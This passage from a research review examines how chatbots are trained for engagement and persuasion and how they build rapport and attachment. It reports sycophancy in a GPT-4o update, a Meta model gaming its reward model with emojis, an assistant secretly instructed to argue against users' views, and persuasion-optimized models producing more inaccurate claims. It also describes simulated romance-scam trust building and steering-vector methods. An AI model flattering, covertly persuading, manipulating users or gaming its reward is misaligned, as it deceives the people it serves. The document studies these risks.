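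OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it did not say how much each change contributed. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

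The update had passed the checks meant to catch such problems. Results from OpenAI's automatic tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process either.

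The A/B test could hardly have exposed flattery as a problem. It measured what people enjoy, so if they enjoy flattery, flattery would count as an improvement. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a release, even when the A/B results are good.

This differed somewhat from what Chai did, because a thumbs-up measures approval, and a user can approve of an answer and leave. OpenAI said that it also looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, which might include how often people return, but it did not define the term or say how much these patterns count. The episode shows that a frontier lab was training on user approval by April 2025, but it does not prove that the lab was training for longer conversations.

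OpenAI also said it had learned how many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less often a year earlier.

### Meta's engagement-trained characters

Meta openly trained for engagement. Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways in their A/B tests. "Breadth" is roughly the share of days on which the average user talked to a character, and "depth" is how much users engaged if they talked to one at all. The researchers don't say whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else.

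The team began with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's own general model. In each round, annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. Several models then wrote possible replies to real users' messages, and the team trained the next version on the highest-scoring ones before training it further with reinforcement learning. In 2023 Chai had only filtered its chatbot's replies, but Irvine and colleagues had named repeated retraining, which they called a "data fly-wheel", as their next step.

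The best versions increased engagement substantially. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, while version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Each figure compares a new version with the one it replaced, so modest gains could add up over several versions. Nie and colleagues say better models were not the only reason engagement grew over the period.

Version 12 failed. Breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time on messages from real users. The chatbot had learned to raise its scores in ways that did not please people, including by using far more emojis. The team concluded that a win rate above 65% should be a warning sign.

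Thumbs-up data had a similar flaw. People tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying things like "thank you" or "have a good night". A model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to be ingratiating, and Nie and colleagues compare this to OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. They also tried predicting whether a user would reply, a signal much like Chai's first label. They used the thumbs-up and reply predictions only to help choose training examples, because a model could too easily exploit them in direct reinforcement learning.

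Chai had reported large gains from predicting replies, while Meta had trouble with the signal, probably because Meta optimized for it more strongly. Choosing the best of four replies can only select something the chatbot was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and over many rounds it can find strange replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

Before the public launch in July 2024, Meta also had people compare its models with GPT-4o. Version 3 won 37% of the comparisons, and version 7 won 46%. Six months of training for social chat had narrowed the gap, but OpenAI's general-purpose model was still slightly ahead. Chai's test against GPT-3.5 had the opposite result. Training for social goals helps, but a strong enough general model can match or beat a weaker model trained for those goals.

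The training also made the model worse at mathematics. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult test, compared with 68% for the original Llama model. A companion app could accept that loss, but a company that wants one model for both homework and companionship would have to avoid it.

Engagement can also rise without any gain in social skill. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and Chai's experiment with delays showed that speed alone affects how long people talk.

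### What publication dates can settle

A large company published first, when Microsoft described a chatbot built for long-term engagement in 2018. Nie and colleagues trace research on training chatbots from their own conversations back to at least 2019. Jason Weston co-wrote both that 2019 work and the Meta paper. Chai, a companion app, then published a complete and cheap method with retention results three years before Meta published its own. Chai was early, but it built its method largely from ideas and models that others had released.

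Microsoft had been running XiaoIce for more than three years when it published the main papers about it, and Meta published more than two years after its own project began. Because the delays are that long, a gap of a few months between two papers is not evidence of which developer was first.

Companies also choose what to publish. Papers about successful chatbots can attract staff, investors and customers, but reporting an experiment that upset users can lead to lawsuits. Meta's account of version 12 is valuable partly because companies rarely admit to such experiments. OpenAI explained its mistake only after the public had seen it. A lab that has published nothing about training for engagement may have done none or a great deal.

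The gap between Chai's 70% and Meta's 19%, the largest gain in depth that Nie and colleagues report, also doesn't show that Chai's methods are better. Chai compared using its reward model with using none, while Meta compared each new model with one that it had already spent months improving. The companies had different users and measured different things, and nobody has tested both systems on the same people.

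## Experiments on changing people's minds

Persuasion is easier to compare across models than retention, because researchers can give many chatbots the same task and score them against the same kind of control group. Nearly all the chatbots in these experiments ran on models from frontier labs or on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what makes a chatbot persuasive, but much less about companion apps.

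### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest of these experiments, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, had 76,977 participants and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The researchers varied several things at once, so the gains can be compared. All gains are in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| What the researchers changed | Added persuasion | Effect without it |
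|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | 10.6 (frontier models) |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model for persuasion, frontier labs' models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | not given |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | 8.5 |

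The first row shows a trend across models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had trained by their own methods.

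The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. Whatever OpenAI changed in post-training therefore had a larger effect on opinions than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The experiment can't show what OpenAI changed, or whether it knew the change would have this effect.

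The number of factual claims explains much of the pattern. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them produce more claims, and tended to make those claims less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

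The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced slightly more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, offers a possible explanation for the inaccuracies: a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

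Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which counts against the idea that companion apps will be unusually persuasive because they know their users. The researchers tried three ways of using it, and none added more than a point: telling the model what the participant thought and why, training models on conversations that included details such as age and political party, and giving the same details to the reward model.

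But a companion app may hold months of confidences, and these models had only a short questionnaire about a stranger. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came a little closer to that situation by having 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had access to the earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the person. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But the kind of personalisation made some difference to how receptive people were to advice, so it remains unclear how much personal information adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

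Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven frontier models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. In their first experiment, a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 22 points, compared with 19 for Grok 4 and 13.5 for a campaign video.

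The instruction to use facts did not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues copied the wording from the *Science* study, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13, averaged over two issues. A developer who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore can't assume that the best published instruction will work with their model.

### A small model with the right training

Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good laptop, produced the most important result for companion apps. It moved opinion by about 6 points with ordinary conversational training and about 9 when the reward model chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

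Hackenburg and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-405B, which took about fifty times as much computing power to train as the small model. On their overall trend, a fiftyfold increase adds about 2.7 points. Choosing among the small model's replies therefore produced roughly the same gain as replacing it with a model that only a few companies could afford to train.

The method is the same best-of-N selection that Chai used to keep people talking, except that Chai's reward model predicted whether a reply would count as engaging, and this one predicted how the user's opinion would change. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so a company that already selects replies for engagement has most of the software it would need to select them for persuasion.

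Some simple statistics show when this works. Suppose the candidate replies vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with their true persuasiveness. The chosen reply will then beat the average candidate by about

ρ × s × m(N)

where m(N) depends only on the number of candidates. It is about 1.0 for four candidates, 1.6 for twelve and 1.9 for twenty. Going from four to twelve triples the cost of writing replies but increases the gain by only 60%. A better reward model raises ρ, which helps at any number of candidates.

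The formula may also explain why frontier models gained so little. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, s is small and its best answer is little better than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the gain of only 0.6 points. The technique may therefore help most with the cheap, less consistent models that small companies use.

A small firm could do this, but not quite as cheaply as the model's size suggests, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers adapted through OpenAI's paid service. Chai had used a version of the much smaller GPT-2.

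The labels were expensive too, because the researchers had to pay people to give their opinions before and after each conversation. A companion app collects free data on whether users reply, buy a subscription or stay after saying goodbye, but not on whether they change their minds about immigration. If a small firm trains a model for persuasion, it can therefore afford to train it only to sell subscriptions and keep users from leaving.

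Small models may not catch up with frontier models without data from real people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the listener. The model became much more persuasive but still less so than frontier models. Simulated listeners may be persuaded by different things than people are, so this is weaker evidence than the *Science* result.

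### Contests with expert humans

A score of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares frontier models with several kinds of human persuader. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was human or AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

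The AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people by 5.6 points. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. They could also win up to £1,000 in prizes.

The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. A tool let them argue with the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. The 43 who returned made about 50% more factual claims than before, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points.

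That lead vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each one, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

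Small models also write far faster than people, so frontier labs aren't the only ones that can offer speed. Speed also doesn't seem to work mainly through rapport. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points, but lowered their feeling of being understood by only about 7. A companion character who sends short, chatty messages at a human pace would lose the main advantage that let the AI win.

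The AI and the human persuaders in these contests were both strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The researchers note that messages from someone we know can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people trust. By the same reasoning, the results may understate how persuasive a chatbot could be to a user who regarded it as a friend.

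The contests also included fundraising, where the AI's opponents were professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

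These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the charity experiment gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on participants' donations. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but losses this large are unlikely to result from how they analysed the data.

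In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Together, the two follow-ups suggest that changing opinions permanently takes repeated persuasion. That would be hard for a campaign, but a companion app talks to many of its users every day.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied repeated conversations by having 770 Italians discuss one topic, such as climate change, with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' confidence in their original views changed little. Those who reported larger changes of opinion tended to trust AI more. But the results are self-reported, the software prompted participants to challenge the chatbot, and there appears to have been no comparison group.

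### Changing opinions and changing actions

Companion companies gain more from what users do than from what they think about politics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no sign that chatbots that are good at changing opinions are also good at getting people to act, so the trials above may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot can influence what users do.

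Researchers asked frontier models to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 combinations, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

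Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies. One reason may be that the conversations changed the opinions of people who disagreed but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. Getting companion app users to renew is like getting signatures from people who already agree, since these users already like the product.

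In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to persuade them to. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people about the promotion lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

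The chatbots changed which book people wanted, but not how much they wanted it. When people could swap their book for a dollar, roughly a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. Steering someone who has already decided to get something may be much easier than making them willing to pay for it. The experiment tested five frontier models, with no significant differences between them, and did not test a companion app.

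### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation under study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people while they use it for their own purposes.

They built an assistant with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI could transfer their preferences from another assistant. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the new assistant before the experiment began, and their trust in it rose slightly.

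The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 people had an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also had an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

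The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. They then gave everyone an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested financial topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, and it had come up in 3.4% of the group's conversations.

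Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so results on different questions can be compared. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

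Part of the explanation is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. If it had no effect at all on them, the whole effect must have come from the other 60%:

0.034 = 0.60 × e + 0.40 × 0, so e = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06

where e is the average effect on someone who saw basic income mentioned. The calculation depends on the assumption that the secret instructions influenced people only through those mentions. It would be wrong if, for example, they had also changed how the assistant talked about the economy in general.

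Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition in their own estimate, counting people as exposed only if they heard the intended argument, because some mentions were neutral or argued the wrong side. Being in the covert group raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert group's average effect by that figure gives an effect of 0.068 on those exposed. This also assumes that the instructions didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. On either estimate, the effect on those exposed was at most about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

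The rarity of the covert arguments therefore does not fully explain their small effect. The arguments were also weak. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income contained about 54 words on it, compared with 212 when the assistant argued openly. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect looked larger among people whose conversations gave the assistant a chance in the day before the final survey, which might mean that it faded quickly. The researchers cancelled a later survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

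The models themselves could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with open conversations, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model that a companion company could run itself, so the test roughly compares what such a company could use with what a frontier lab sells. The open model was less persuasive, but still easily persuasive enough to be a concern.

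People in the covert group were also less willing to keep using the assistant than those with an unmodified one, and more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. The differences were small, at a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But a company that depends on renewals has little reason to accept even a small loss of goodwill to change users' views on welfare policy.

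This was the longest of the trials, and the only one in which people knew the chatbot well before it began arguing with them. But the chatbot was an assistant for searching the web and planning trips, not a character people might become attached to. Participants who trusted it more at the start showed a larger effect (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade is therefore still unknown.

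### What comes up in a companion app

The total effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on how far each conversation moves people and how often the subject comes up. Politics rarely comes up. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000. On the researchers' own platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

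A companion app, by contrast, has many chances to persuade users to do what its owner wants. Every conversation ends, so the character could always ask the user to stay. The app can offer users on a free plan a paid one at any time, and a character that asks about someone's day is already inviting them to disclose something. In the arithmetic above, the 0.60 would become nearly 1, and the app could repeat the attempt daily. Even weak attempts might then have a larger total effect than a strong political argument that most people never hear.

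None of the trials above measures how strong that push is. The closest work is an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) on manipulative farewell messages meant to keep people from leaving, though it used a chatbot built to resemble companion apps.

A limited search of research papers found no trial that compares the persuasiveness of a real companion app with that of a frontier model. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compares people who use Replika with people who use ChatGPT, but it examines how they see their chatbots, not whether the chatbots change their minds. Frontier models get much more attention. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets out a method for measuring effects on attitudes and behaviour and applies it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

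The basic version of the missing trial would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a companion app or a frontier model, have both make the same case, and compare the results with a control group. Testing the effect of a long relationship would be harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people to love a character for a year. They could instead recruit people who already have such a relationship and randomly assign them to hear the case from their own character or an unfamiliar chatbot. This would probably require the app company's cooperation.

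## Experiments on rapport and attachment

Chatbots can make people feel close to them without a specialised companion model. Researchers have shown this with general models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in one case using a single sentence of instructions. It is much less clear whether feeling close to a chatbot makes people easier to influence, because few experiments have measured both.

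### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues made the warm and cold versions of their chatbot with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, so that the next layer received

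h + λv

instead of h. Here h stands for the activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. At λ = 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. Positive doses make it warmer, and negative doses make it colder.

To find v, the researchers built about 16,000 training examples from conversations written by language models. Each example contained two replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Software then adjusted v, without changing Llama itself, until adding v made Llama more likely to write the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting v made it more likely to write the other.

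Instructing a chatbot to be warm is simpler than steering it, but users can override the instruction. In one test, simulated users asked for a different style halfway through the conversation, for example by telling a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend. The instructed chatbots' scores shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25. At the steering strengths used in the trials, the steered model scored within about 5% of the original on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

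The researchers worked at universities and the UK AI Security Institute. They had no data from companion apps, and they trained the vector on eight high-end chips. This suggests that developers don't need millions of intimate conversations to build an appealing companion. The frontier labs have no advantage here either, since anyone can download Llama and do the same. The trials did not include Replika or any other companion app, so a specialised product might still do better.

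### Four weeks of warm and cold chatbots

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 participants in total. In one, 2,028 people talked to the chatbot every weekday. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. In both trials, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal wellbeing or British policy, and gave some of the chatbots summaries of earlier conversations.

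The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
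| Wanting to discuss problems with it, or acting on its advice | +2.7 |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed as much because people got used to the cold chatbot as because they tired of the warm one.

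By contrast, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. That can't easily explain the difference between warm and cold versions, because both groups were losing the same income.

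Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a distinction from research on addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. By their estimate, giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would put one more person in that group. For people who also discussed personal topics, it would take only 11. These estimates are rough, because the study measured wanting with one question that each person answered four times.

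Engagement and attachment both peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to λ = 0.5. People liked it less at λ = 1, perhaps because it claimed more feeling than they would accept from a machine. A company could find the peak by trial and error, but a short A/B test would overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot over time. A company that used thirty-day retention tests, as Chai did, might end up favoring whatever brings people back, even as they enjoy it less.

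The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants either leave at the end of the study or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. On average, warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version too. The behavioural evidence that warmth creates attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

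Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not detectably increase its appeal. It did move people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, a fifth of the effect of warmth. Even if companion apps have better memory than general-purpose assistants, this trial gives little reason to think that memory alone would make users much fonder of them in the first month.

The warm versions of the AI lifted people's mood by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they had no detectable effect on anxiety, depression, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, apparently because the policy group had improved.

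### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with a frontier lab's own product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss a daily personal question, a daily impersonal question or whatever they liked. Of the nine groups, the one with the engaging voice and personal questions came closest to using a companion app.

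People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But among people with equal daily use, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than those using text. People who answered personal questions also scored slightly lower than those who chose their own topics. By this measure, making ChatGPT more like a companion did not make people more dependent on it.

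Because that comparison includes only people who talked for the same time, it would hide any dependence that a pleasant voice causes by keeping people talking. Ordinary ChatGPT may also have been quite friendly already, leaving less room for a difference than in Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold versions.

The trial is better known for its finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm. They controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might have turned to ChatGPT because of it. Average dependence was also low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Loneliness fell slightly across the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the change could have come from the season or something else that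 month.

### Replacing an existing companion

For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues recruited people who had used companion apps, whereas most people in the ChatGPT trial never had. Once a week for four weeks, 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talked with a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told it little more than that it was an AI companion who should listen and keep its replies short. It could use their earlier conversations but had no invented personality or life story. Participants rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companions.

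In the first week, many ratings of the plain chatbot were already close to those of people's own companions. The gap widened on 16 of the 22 measures in the second week, then began to close in the third. On attachment, the plain chatbot scored 0.79 points lower than people's own companions on a seven-point scale in week two, and 0.24 points lower in week four. By week four, 13 of the 22 measures showed no statistically detectable difference.

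People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot, which suggests that they brought their expectations with them rather than building a relationship from nothing in a month. About a quarter of participants had dropped out by week four. If those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, that could explain some of the narrowing.

Some large gaps remained. People still rated their own companion 0.8 points higher on questions such as whether it was irreplaceable, and expected to be more upset if they lost it. Similarly, loyal users of MiniMax's Talkie complained that a better model had spoiled a familiar character. A companion company's advantage may therefore lie more in the character a user already knows, which a rival can't easily copy, than in its model's skill. Tait's account of Vera shows that a customised general-purpose assistant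 can become such a character too.

### Closeness with a supposed stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) is the simplest demonstration, and it used Google's PaLM 2, a model that was already old when the results came out. In the study, 492 German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to a series of questions with a partner. Some pairs had small-talk questions and others had personal ones. The participants did not know that their partner's answers had been written in advance, either by another student in a laboratory or by PaLM 2, which had been given a one-sentence request to invent six typical students and answer as them.

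When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real students after the personal questions (4.48 compared with 3.85 on a nine-point scale). Small talk produced no clear difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that attributes closeness to warm replies that make people feel understood. PaLM 2 wrote its answers before the conversations began, so they could not show any understanding of the participants, but confiding first was apparently enough to create closeness.

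Companion apps usually can't rely on users mistaking the character for a person. Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, though closeness still grew by about a point during the conversation. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that AI creates more closeness than people do only when it passes for human. Their data don't firmly establish that condition, since the label had no statistically significant effect on the gap between AI and human partners. The comparison also rests on the answers of six invented students and six real ones, so a few reserved people could have lowered the human average.

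### From closeness to influence

People will take a chatbot's advice without having any history with it. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. The important question for companion apps is how much a bond with the chatbot increases people's willingness to follow its advice.

A friendly tone by itself does not seem to make an assistant more persuasive. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. Some versions added praise and emojis,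 some explained the arguments through the person's job or hobbies, and some did both.

The plain version of the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either friendliness or personal explanations made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. However, the friendliness amounted to little more than "Great question" and a few emojis, and people are unlikely to form a bond with an assistant while discussing a flood budget.

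Fraud provides a closer test. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks winning a victim's trust by text message, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage through platonic conversations with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer exchanged messages with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was a trained member of university staff, and the other was a chatbot that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some use of GPT-4o.

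The volunteers trusted the chatbot more overall than the human partners. If they trusted both equally, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust but uncertain for how reliable the partners seemed. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The chatbot succeeded with 46% (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four).

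This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can win people's trust over several days and then get them to do something. It is weaker evidence that they did it because of that trust. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training and did this as part of their ordinary jobs, while real scammers have months of practice. The result would also have changed considerably if a few of the 22 people had decided differently. Finally, the volunteers did not know they were talking to software, whereas companion app users do.

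Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. Scam operations face even less outside scrutiny than companion apps do, but the conversational AI they used was a frontier lab's general product.

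Warmth could also influence people by making a chatbot agree with them. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, although both settings were more extreme than any they used in the trials. A very warm chatbot might therefore strengthen what people already believe while doing little to change their minds. Trials that measure only how far people move towards an assigned position would miss much of that effect.

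### Is it really attachment?

Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 12-study review led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. Impram and Szabo accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but find that the evidence is not enough to show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

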